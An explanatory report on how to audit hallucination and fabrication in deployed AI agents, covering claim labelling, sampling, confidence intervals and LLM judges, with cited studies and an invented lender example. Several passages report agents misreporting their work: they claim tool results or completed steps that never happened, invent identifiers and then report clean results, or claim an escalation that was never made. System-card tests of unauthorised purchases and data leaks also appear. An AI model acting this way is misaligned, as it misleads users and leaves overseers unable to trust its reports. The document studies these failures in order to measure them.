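# Measuring hallucination and fabrication in deployed AI agents: severity, abstention and consistency

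## What counts as hallucination, fabrication, hedging and escalation

In artificial intelligence, a *hallucination* is a statement that a system presents as fact even though it is false or the evidence it should rest on does not support it. The term mostly concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing a fragment at a time. These models can describe a court case, a drug dose or a refund rule just as fluently when it does not exist as when it does. Researchers first applied the word to machine translations that had become disconnected from the source sentence, then to summaries, then to answers about the world in general. More recently they have applied it to *agents*, language models that companies connect to documents and software so that the models can look things up, take actions and report on what they did.

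To measure how much of an agent's output is made up, evaluators have to decide what to test and what to count as an error. Both decisions change the result, sometimes by a lot.

### The agent and the model inside it

A *deployed agent* is a language model together with the instructions, tools, documents and safeguards in place when real users interact with it. Suppose a lender has an agent on its website that answers questions about customers' accounts, explains why the lender refused a loan, states fees with a link to the policy document behind each one, and can pass a case to staff. The lender rents the model from an AI company, and the model was not trained on the lender's fee schedule. The lender has added a search step that fetches passages from policy documents (*retrieval*), tools that look up accounts, a page of written instructions, a memory of the conversation so far, and a filter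 that checks replies before they are sent.

Each part changes what the customer reads, sometimes for the worse. Retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks, but the model can still misread a passage. Memory can carry a wrong figure from an early reply into every later one. The filter can block correct replies as well as false ones. For this reason, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and its *harness* together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

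*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much the harness, the software around a model, matters. It analyzes 33,583 recorded runs with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called its tools in 61% of runs when it had to write the calls out as text, and in 93.5% when it used a dedicated tool-calling interface. The models in the study are old by now, but the finding about the harness is less dated.

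Tools also make new errors possible. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models for calls to tools that do not exist and for inputs that no tool accepts. Some leading models made no such calls when all the tools were in a single list, but began to make them when the researchers merged tools from several servers, where two tools can share a name or one can hide another. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice. A factory's agent, asked to report quality problems at a bonding station, made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality with no defects, although the right data was there. A checker who compared the agent's summary with the empty result would have found that they agreed. In a later controlled test, the model invented 43% of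 the identifiers it passed in 72 tool calls with free-text fields.

Instructions can affect an agent's behaviour as much as tools can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports tests in simulated workplaces where an agent could make unauthorised purchases, leak data or do similar damage. Adding an instruction on when to stop and ask for approval cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests measured unintended actions rather than false statements, so the figures do not carry over to hallucination, but they suggest that the effect of an instruction has to be measured separately for each model. OpenAI also left out the standard developer prompt used in its own products when it tested whether models mislead users.

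A lender that quotes its supplier's published hallucination rate is therefore quoting a figure for a different system from its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly treats reliability in general as dependent on the operating context and on what the agent has authority to do.

### Contradicted, unsupported, false

An answer usually mixes right and wrong statements, so checkers assess it one *claim* at a time. A claim is the smallest statement that can be verified on its own.

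A claim can contradict the material the agent was working from. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the agency approved it in 2019. A claim can also be unsupported, meaning that no passage confirms or contradicts it. Researchers often call the first kind *intrinsic* and the second *extrinsic*, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. In work on summaries, it means that the source cannot confirm the claim, which may still be true. Cossio uses it for claims that conflict with the training data or with reality. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are therefore safer labels for an audit.

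An unsupported claim can be true. Suppose the lender's search step fails and returns nothing, and the agent tells a customer that early repayment costs 1% of the balance because many loan agreements in its training text had that fee. Even if the lender's fee happens to be 1%, the auditor should still mark the claim as unsupported, because the same behaviour will produce a wrong number if the lender changes its fee.

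Researchers define hallucination differently. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts a correct fact as a hallucination if the model's training data do not support it. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of image descriptions, count any claim more specific than the picture supports. Under these rules, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background.

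Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that such definitions share one structure and differ in what they take as the truth. Their example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the source. Someone who studies factual questions would call it correct. To settle such cases an evaluator has to state

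- the *reference world*, meaning the body of facts that counts as true;
- the *view*, meaning the part of those facts that the system could see;
- the *conflict policy*, meaning which source wins when two disagree.

For the lender, the reference world might be the fee schedule in force on the day of the answer plus the customer's account record. The view is whatever the search step and the tools returned. The conflict policy might rank the current schedule above older ones, and both above the model's general knowledge. If the search step returns last year's schedule and the agent accurately reports its outdated fee, the answer is a hallucination under the definition used here because it is false in the reference world, even though it matches the retrieved document. The document store needs fixing in this case, rather than the model.

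Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than that in one respect. They sort claims into true, false and unknown, and only a false claim makes an answer a hallucination. A fee that no document supports or contradicts would be unknown. This keeps gaps in the auditor's own records from inflating the error rate, but the wider definition seems better for a customer agent, because the lender promised that fees would be backed by a policy document and an unsupported fee breaks that promise. An auditor who records contradicted and unsupported claims separately can report the rate under either definition.

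Agents add a further source of truth, which is what the agent itself has seen and done. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination in agents, divides unfaithful actions into three kinds. The first goes against the task instructions. The second goes against the interaction history, as when an agent ignores the result of an earlier step. The third goes against what the agent observes, as when it clicks a button that is not on the page. In one test case, an agent is seeking a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories when the colleague asks something outside its task. The agent replies "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it was given. The error rates in *MIRAGE-Bench* are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are of historical interest only.

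Zhang and colleagues separate hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones. An agent that opens the wrong page because it is unfamiliar with the software has made a mistake without misperceiving anything. Liu and colleagues agree, but they also exclude cases where an agent understands its situation and ignores its instructions, which *MIRAGE-Bench* would include. An audit of what customers are told can use the narrower definition for these cases. If the lender's agent discusses a topic that its instructions forbid, that is a fault to log, but it is a hallucination only if the agent states something false or unsupported.

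### Fabrication

A *fabrication* is a hallucination in which the agent invents something specific, such as a source, figure, rule, event or action. "Early repayment usually costs something" may be unsupported, but "section 7.4 sets a £150 charge" is a fabrication if there is no section 7.4. It is sometimes unclear whether the agent invented a wrong figure or misread a real one, but an auditor can usually tell from the retrieval logs. Fabrications are worth counting separately because they look as if the agent looked them up, which gives a customer more reason to act on them. They are also among the easier errors to confirm, since an auditor can check whether, for example, a cited section exists.

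Fabrication does not imply intent. Gurram found agents reporting tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and traced most of this to a harness rule that ended a run as soon as a final answer appeared. In 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models ran no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, so the call never ran and the answer gave the result the model predicted. We can classify such an answer without a theory of what the model "knew", because it reports tool output that is not in the log.

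### Where a yes-or-no label fails

In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on text generation, objects to classifying every statement as either a hallucination or not. His examples come from texts that people had checked by hand. In one, a basketball report names the leading scorer of the Grizzlies and adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. This is true, but Thomas played for the other team, and most readers will think he played for the Grizzlies. The lender's agent would mislead in the same way if it told a customer in month 14 of a loan only that early repayment is free after month 24.

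Other cases depend on what a word means. Readers disagreed over whether a sentence about a team's "frontcourt" was false, because some took the term to cover two players and others three. There is also no agreed answer to whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". A medical summary that reports both no family history of bowel disease and a father with colon cancer must contain an error, but nobody can tell which statement is wrong. Likely inferences are even harder to judge. A commenter under the post pointed out that "insulin-dependent" follows from a record of type 1 diabetes but not type 2, so a grader without medical knowledge could mark either inference wrongly.

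Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. This is the right aim for an agent that talks to customers, but it makes the label depend on what a reader would infer, and two careful graders can disagree about that. A workable compromise is to give literally true but misleading claims their own label, allow "cannot be settled" as a verdict, and define contested words before grading starts.

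### One question, five answers

A customer of the invented lender asks what it would cost to pay off a loan today. The fee schedule sets an early repayment fee of 1% of the remaining balance during the first 24 months. The loan is 14 months old with £8,000 left, so the correct fee is £80. These figures and the replies below are also invented.

| Type of answer | What the customer reads | What the lender's logs show |
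|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | The fee is £80, 1% of your £8,000 balance (with a link to the fee schedule). | The agent fetched the schedule and the account, and both match. |
| Fabrication | The fee is £150 under section 7.4 of your loan terms. | The terms have no section 7.4 and no flat charge. |
| Hedged guess | It is probably 1% or 2%, as with most lenders, but I am not certain. | The agent fetched nothing about fees. |
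| Abstention | I cannot find the repayment terms for your loan, so I cannot give you the fee. | The search returned no fee schedule. |
| Escalation | I have passed your question to our loans team. | A new case is in the team's queue. |

A *hedge* is wording that marks a statement as uncertain while still making it. A customer who reads the third reply still comes away with a number. Liu and colleagues advise evaluators to keep "X is true" and "X is likely true" apart when they extract claims, and an audit should likewise record the claim and the hedge separately. Otherwise an agent could avoid being marked wrong by adding "probably" to any claim, even a citation, as in "probably under section 7.4".

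*Abstention* means declining to answer because the information is missing or too weak. Whether abstaining was right depends on the third column. If the schedule was in the document store and a sensible search would have found it, the customer goes without an answer that the lender could have given.

*Escalation* means handing the case to a person or system able to resolve it. An evaluator cannot tell from the reply alone whether this happened. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end the conversation by confirming the booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If the loans team's queue is empty, the fifth reply is also a fabrication, and arguably a worse one than the invented section, because the customer will wait for a call that nobody plans to make.

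### What an audit has to report

A single hallucination rate cannot adequately describe a deployed agent, because an agent that declined every question would score zero. Gurram found that a runtime monitor lowered the share of wrong answers mainly by abstaining. An audit therefore needs to measure at least four quantities.

*Frequency* is how often claims or answers are wrong, and the report must specify which. If ten answers contain ten claims each, and one claim in every answer is false, the error rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer.

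*Severity* is how much harm an error could do if someone relied on it, rated separately from how often it occurs. A wrong branch opening time and a wrong reason for a refused loan each count as one error when measuring frequency, but the second could do more harm.

Measuring *behaviour when information is missing* requires *unanswerable questions*, which are test questions that cannot be answered from the information available to the agent. The audit reports how often the agent abstains, escalates, guesses or fabricates on these questions, and how often it declines questions it could have answered.

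*Repeated-query consistency* is the degree to which the agent gives the same substantive answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. If the lender's agent quotes £80 in the morning and £150 in the afternoon, a tester who asks only once will record either a correct answer or a fabrication, depending on when they ask.

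## Choosing which conversations and questions to test

An error rate describes only the conversations it was measured on. The lender could draw a random sample from last month's traffic to estimate how often the agent makes things up in ordinary use. It could collect conversations that customers complained about to check whether a new version handles the cases that an old one got wrong. It could also write questions with known answers to test for a particular weakness, such as inventing terms for a loan that the lender does not sell. A thorough audit uses all three sources and reports their results separately, because the same agent could fabricate in 3% of random conversations and 40% of those that customers complained about.

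### Random samples of real traffic

In a simple random sample, every conversation from a given period has the same chance of selection. The lender should draw from the complete log, including conversations that customers abandoned or that ended with a transfer to staff, because those may contain some of the worst errors. It should also draw whole conversations rather than single replies. An agent can carry an error from one reply into the next, so an auditor learns much less from ten replies in one conversation than from ten replies in different conversations.

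Say the lender checks 600 random conversations and finds fabrications in 18 of them (all of the lender's figures in this section are invented). The observed rate is 3.0%, but a different 600 would probably have given a slightly different count. A *confidence interval* is a range that allows for this. If the lender repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which works well for small percentages, is

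(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.7%. If the lender had promised its board a rate below 4%, this sample could not show that it had kept the promise. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many conversations.

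An agent may still make critical errors, such as giving a wrong reason for refusing a loan, even if none of the 600 sampled conversations contains one. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. With 600 conversations, the true rate could therefore still be near 0.5%, or about 100 conversations a month for a lender that handles 20,000.

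To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the lender needs about 3,000 conversations without a critical error. One error among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%, so to allow for one error, the lender should plan for about 4,700 conversations from the start. These calculations also assume that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the limit from 600 conversations in which they found no critical errors is about 0.6% instead of 0.5%.

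### Rare topics with high stakes

Few customers ask the lender why it refused them a loan. If 2% of conversations are about refusals, a random sample of 600 will contain about 12 of them. If one of those 12 contained a fabrication, the 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate would run from about 1.5% to 35%, which is too wide to be useful.

*Stratified sampling* solves this by dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. The lender might check 300 conversations about refusals and 300 about everything else:

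| Topic | Share of traffic | Conversations checked | Conversations with a fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loans | 2% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Everything else | 98% | 300 | 6 | 2% |

Adding the rows together gives 30 fabrications in 600 conversations, or 5%. That overstates the overall rate, because refusals make up half of the sample but only 2% of the traffic. The lender has to weight each rate by its share of traffic, which gives 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.1%.

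The interval for refusals now runs from about 5% to 12%, which is narrow enough to show that the agent does worse on them. The overall rate is now less precise, because only 300 conversations represent nearly all of the traffic. The lender should publish the 8% rate for refusals alongside the 2.1% overall rate, because the higher rate applies to customers whose applications failed.

Software will usually have to sort the conversations into topics, and it will put some refusals under "everything else". This does not bias the overall rate as long as the lender calculates the traffic shares from the same labels. But the 8% applies only to conversations that the software recognized as refusals, so the auditor should check some of the others for refusals phrased in unusual ways.

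### Estimating the rate before release

A new version of an agent has no traffic to sample, but its developers can replay old traffic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes taking real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cutting them off before a reply, and having the new model write that reply. Graders then look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. OpenAI described fabricated facts as very rare overall, but said its grader for them was relatively imprecise.

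To test the accuracy of such forecasts, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with the rates in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for a forecast of 30 cases per 100,000 conversations would mean a real rate of 20 or 45. Half of the errors were at least that large. Such forecasts are accurate enough to reveal a tenfold increase before release, but too rough to confirm that a model meets a tight limit.

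Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. A lender cannot close a customer's account again to see what the new version would report. For coding agents, OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and a record of earlier tool calls. A grader asked to tell real runs from simulated ones picked the simulated run as real 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The lender could replay conversations using a copy of its account system. Replay also leaves the customer's earlier messages fixed, so it cannot show how a conversation would have gone if the new version had answered differently from the beginning.

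### Conversations that users flagged

For a test in its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details, and had Astra answer them. OpenAI then measured how often Astra's replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the error the user had flagged.

An audit needs to measure both repeats of flagged errors and errors overall, because a model can avoid an old error and make a new one. If the lender's agent once invented a £150 fee and now invents a £200 fee, it has stopped repeating the flagged error but the customer is no better off. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall.

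Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were especially large when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI published the rates as a chart and warned readers not to treat them as production rates, which it expects to be much lower because it chose these conversations for being especially prone to hallucination.

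The choice of conversations can also make a new model look more accurate than it is. If two models each make errors in 3% of conversations, but in different ones, a test made up entirely of the older model's errors would make the newer model look far better, even though it is no more accurate in general. OpenAI acknowledges this effect elsewhere in the Astra card, in a test of prompts designed to trick models into giving dangerous help. It says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected on that test because the prompts targeted earlier models. How much the effect contributes to Astra's lead on factual errors depends on which models' replies the users had flagged. A lender can reduce the problem by adding the new version's own errors to the test set after each release, and by also comparing versions on random conversations.

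People also complain only about the errors they notice. A customer will spot a wrong name or an impossible balance, but few will check whether section 7.4 of their loan terms exists. A test set built from complaints may therefore contain too few of the most believable fabrications.

Such a set is still an inexpensive and useful way to track changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document dated October 7, includes the same kind of test. Three weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the updated model made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. An update meant to change an agent's tone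 can therefore coincide with a loss of accuracy. The next models followed within weeks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. The lender should rerun its own flagged conversations whenever it moves to a new version.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to test what the model claims about its own capabilities, so the score is not a general hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

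### Planted questions with known answers

With real conversations, someone has to work out the right answer to each question before grading the reply. An auditor can avoid this by deciding the facts first and then writing documents based on them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, built a test called RIKER this way. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, rents and dates, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three kinds of document, as in a real company. Because every question comes from the database, a program can score the answers without a human or a second language model as judge.

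Some of RIKER's questions ask for a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. A model's *grounding* score is the share of these questions it answers correctly. Other questions have no answer in the documents because they ask about a person or company that the documents never mention, though the name is as plausible as the names that do appear, or about a detail that a particular lease lacks, such as a pet deposit. A model's *fabrication* rate is the share of these unanswerable questions for which it invents an answer.

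Roig tested 33 models, giving them documents totalling about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Fewer models could handle the longer sets. These are the results for four of the eleven models that Roig tested at every length:

| Model | Grounding at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens | Fabrication at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% / 94.0% / 88.8% | 40.9% / 9.6% / 15.2% |
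| Mistral-Large-3 | 90.2% / 89.4% / 80.5% | 28.4% / 40.0% / 36.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 84.5% / 87.6% / 81.4% | 6.8% / 15.8% / 24.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6% / 91.4% / 47.3% | 10.2% / 22.9% / 78.6% |

These models are well behind the current ones, so their rates are mainly of historical interest, and the gap between the columns is more instructive. At 128,000 tokens, Mistral-Large-3 answered 89% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 40% of the questions that had no answer. In a follow-up with 150 questions of each type, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 had similar grounding scores (95.1% and 96.7%) but very different fabrication rates (17.3% and 2.1%).

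A model can read documents well and still fabricate often because reading and fabrication scores reward different behaviour. When every question has an answer in the documents, a model that always returns the closest match will do well, since it never has to say that nothing matches. If asked for the rent of a tenant who does not exist, the same model will give another tenant's rent or make one up, and an audit with only answerable questions cannot detect this.

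The effect of document length is less clear. From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, fabrication rose for only four of the eleven models, although Roig writes that most models fabricated more at longer lengths. The shortest set had only about 11 questions without answers. Roig asked each of them eight times, but one question could still move a model's rate by nine percentage points. Roig suspects that the small number of questions explains the odd 40.9% rate for Qwen3-Next-80B. Between the two longer sets, which had more such questions, the rate rose for nine of the eleven models, though for some only slightly. An auditor should therefore test the lender's agent with as much text as it handles in practice, and with many different questions.

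A fabrication rate on planted questions is also a poor estimate of the rate in real traffic. If one customer in 50 asks about something that does not exist, an agent that fabricates on 17.3% of such questions will do so in about 0.35% of all conversations. Roig similarly treats success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for good performance on real documents.

The lender could add a few invented loan products to a test copy of its document store, then ask the agent about their fees and about products that aren't in the store. Using new products and documents for each audit would stop developers from tuning the agent to known questions. Results should remain comparable between audits if the agent is reasonably good. When Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings, overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for each of the two best models, but by 6.1 points for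 the weakest.

### Testing through the interface that customers use

Even well-chosen questions can give the wrong rate if the auditor tests a different version of the agent from the one customers use. This became a point of dispute before the 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy.

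In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rates by chatbot were about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When asked how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

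Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, which lets other software use a model directly, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's responses through the API and the website and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, but it shows only that the website could have done better. The nonprofit, by contrast, compared the two routes. How much this settles depends on how many voting questions the comparison included and how closely the answers agreed.

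AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) covers an earlier test that also used APIs, and notes that this is not quite how people query chatbots. OpenAI similarly says that it ran the tests behind its launch results for Astra in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its instructions and tools are different.

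The lender can avoid the dispute by sending its test questions through the chat window on its website, using test accounts with realistic loans. If that is too slow for the full set, it can send a random subset through both the website and the API and compare the answers question by question. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the agent gets 10 wrong only through the API and 2 wrong only on the website. If the route made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the API results probably overstate the error rate that customers face.

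Comparing only the total number of errors could miss such differences. For example, the website's filter might remove five errors while its search step adds five others, so both routes would have the same error rate. The auditor should therefore read the conversations in which the two routes disagree and trace each difference to the instruction, tool or filter that caused it.

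## Checking an agent's claims against the evidence

After choosing the conversations, the lender has to decide which of the agent's statements are wrong. An auditor saves the full record of each conversation, splits the agent's answers into claims, finds the evidence that could settle each claim, labels the claim, and counts the labels. The person or model that assigns the labels is the *grader*. A mistake at any of these steps changes the final rate.

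### From a conversation to labelled claims

The record has to show what the agent could see when it answered. For the lender, that means the conversation, the versions of the model and its instructions, every passage the search step returned, every tool call with its result, and any change the filter made to the reply. The auditor should keep copies of the documents instead of links, because the lender may replace its fee schedule between the conversation and the audit.

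Each claim has to make sense without the sentences around it, so "it ends after month 24" becomes "the early repayment fee ends after month 24 of the loan". Language models can split an answer into such claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-step method for open-ended questions. The o3 model first listed every factual claim relevant to the question. It then took up to ten claims at a time, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. It also received the question and the whole answer at this second step, which helps when a claim depends on context.

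Suppose a customer with the loan from the earlier example (14 months old, £8,000 left, a 1% fee until month 24) asks about paying it off. The agent's reply, also invented, contains five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The balance is £8,000. | The account lookup shows £8,000. | Supported |
| A 1% fee applies in month 14. | The fee schedule sets 1% for the first 24 months. | Supported |
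| The fee is £80. | This follows from the two claims above. | Supported |
| A settlement letter will arrive within three working days. | No policy document gives a delivery time. | Unsupported |
| Paying early removes the loan from your credit file. | Credit agencies keep settled loans on file for years. | Contradicted |

Three of the five claims are supported. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses this share, 60%, as a faithfulness score and the remaining 40% as the hallucination score. Both scores depend on how finely the grader splits the answer. A grader that counted the first three claims as one, since they all lead to the £80, would report a hallucination score of 67% for the same reply. The auditor should therefore write down the splitting rules before starting and use the same rules for every version of the agent.

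A grader has to check each claim against evidence that suits it: the account record for facts about a customer, the policy documents for the lender's terms, and outside sources for general facts. If it checked the credit-file claim only against the fee schedule, it would call the claim unsupported and miss that it is false. If it looked up the 1% fee on the open web, it would find other lenders' fees and might mark a correct claim as contradicted.

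### Counting by claim and by answer

A low error rate by claim can mean a much higher one by answer. If a share c of claims is wrong, errors occur independently, and every answer contains k claims, the share of answers with at least one error is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, 5.5% of seven-claim answers contain at least one error. In practice errors often come in groups, because one misread document can make several claims wrong. At the same error rate, a thousand seven-claim answers contain 56 wrong claims. These would affect 5.6% of answers if each were in a different answer, but only 1.4% if they came four to an answer.

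OpenAI published both kinds of rate for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines them as the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of answers with at least one major factual error, as judged by a grading model with web access. The news site Aigazine reports that the rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking were 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers, so a reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the model. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), lists 93.9% of ChatGPT answers as free of errors when the model could search, which leaves 6.1% with at least one.

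Dividing 5.8 by 0.8 suggests about seven claims per answer, but the rate by answer leaves out minor errors, which the rate by claim includes. In an older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. It averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, about 29% of those answers would have contained at least one, far more than the 4.8% with a major error. Most of the errors must have been minor, or many of them must have fallen in the same answers.

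OpenAI's two system cards also give very different rates for GPT-5 Thinking. According to Aigazine, the December card put it at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. Compared with the August card, the rate by claim fell by three quarters while the rate by answer rose by half. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, but an update seems unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. A change in the prompts, the grader or how answers are split into claims would explain it more easily. Comparing models is therefore reasonable only within a single card.

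The share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain an error can improve by different amounts, even within one test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, on prompts where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Longer answers could explain the gap, because a fifth more claims per answer would cancel much of the gain. The gap could also arise if some answers originally had several errors, since fixing one would still leave the answer wrong.

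For the lender's customers, the rate by answer matters more than the rate by claim. An agent can lower its rate by claim by repeating the customer's name, balance and start date in every reply. The rate by claim is still useful for comparing agents that write answers of different lengths, so the lender should publish both rates and say whether minor errors count.

### Errors before the final answer

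A correct answer can rest on a mistaken step. Suppose the lender's search step returns the fee schedule for car loans, and the agent presents it as the schedule for personal loans. The fee happens to be 1% in both, so the agent still gives the customer the correct fee of £80, and a grader who sees only the reply will pass it.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trajel, a dataset for studying errors inside an agent's run. It contains 225 recorded runs in which several agents worked together on simulated industrial maintenance, covering 42 tasks and six model configurations. In one run, the agents had to find out whether a chiller's water flow had shown anomalies in a particular week. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. The answer sounds plausible, and a reader could detect the error only by checking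 the tool's empty result.

Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels, or 68%. A language model acting as judge labelled the same runs. Reviewers and judge could both assign more than one type of hallucination to a run:

| Type | What an agent did | Runs in which reviewers found it | Share of these in which the judge found it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skipped a required step or claimed to have completed it | 95 | 82% |
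| Factual | Contradicted the data | 65 | 77% |
| Scope | Acted outside its assigned role | 49 | 67% |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that did not follow | 21 | 19% |
| Referential | Referred to an earlier result or object that did not exist | 17 | 18% |

Some of the scope cases involve correct statements from the wrong agent, so the 68% overstates how often the agents made things up. The last two rows are more worrying because the judge missed more than four in five of the logical and referential errors, and the referential ones are close to what this audit calls fabrication. This may be partly because the judge's instructions had slots for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate slot for tool results.

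The reviewers also recorded where the hallucinations began, placing 58 in responses and 121 in earlier actions, reasoning and tool results. Checking only the responses would have missed the origin of about two thirds of them.

Counting only whether a run contained any hallucination, the judge and the reviewers compared as follows:

| | Reviewers found a hallucination | Reviewers found none |
|---|---|---|
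| Judge flagged the run | 141 | 36 |
| Judge passed the run | 12 | 35 |

The judge caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs, a *sensitivity* of 92%. It also flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, a *false-alarm rate* of 51%. Judge and reviewers agreed on 79% of runs, but a judge that flags most runs will often agree by luck when most runs are bad. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

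The judge flagged 79.0% of runs and the reviewers flagged 68.3%. They would agree by chance on 0.790 × 0.683 + 0.210 × 0.317 = 60.6% of runs, so kappa is (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 0.46 may overstate how well the judge and reviewers agree independently. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but the reviewers' files included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first.

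About 80% of the judge's flags were right, mainly because hallucinations were so common in these runs. If only 3% of the lender's conversations contained a hallucination, a grader with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would flag more than half of all conversations, and only about one flag in 19 would be right.

Finding the step that caused an error is harder than noticing the error. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. Of these, 443 ended in a hallucinated answer. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. They sorted the errors into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and interaction with people) and 14 subcategories, such as a badly worded search query or a wrong input to a tool.

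Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, finding the responsible step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. On tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Deciding whether a run was hallucinated was also hard. GPT-5 classified 70.6% of runs correctly, whereas answering "hallucinated" every time would have been correct for 64%.

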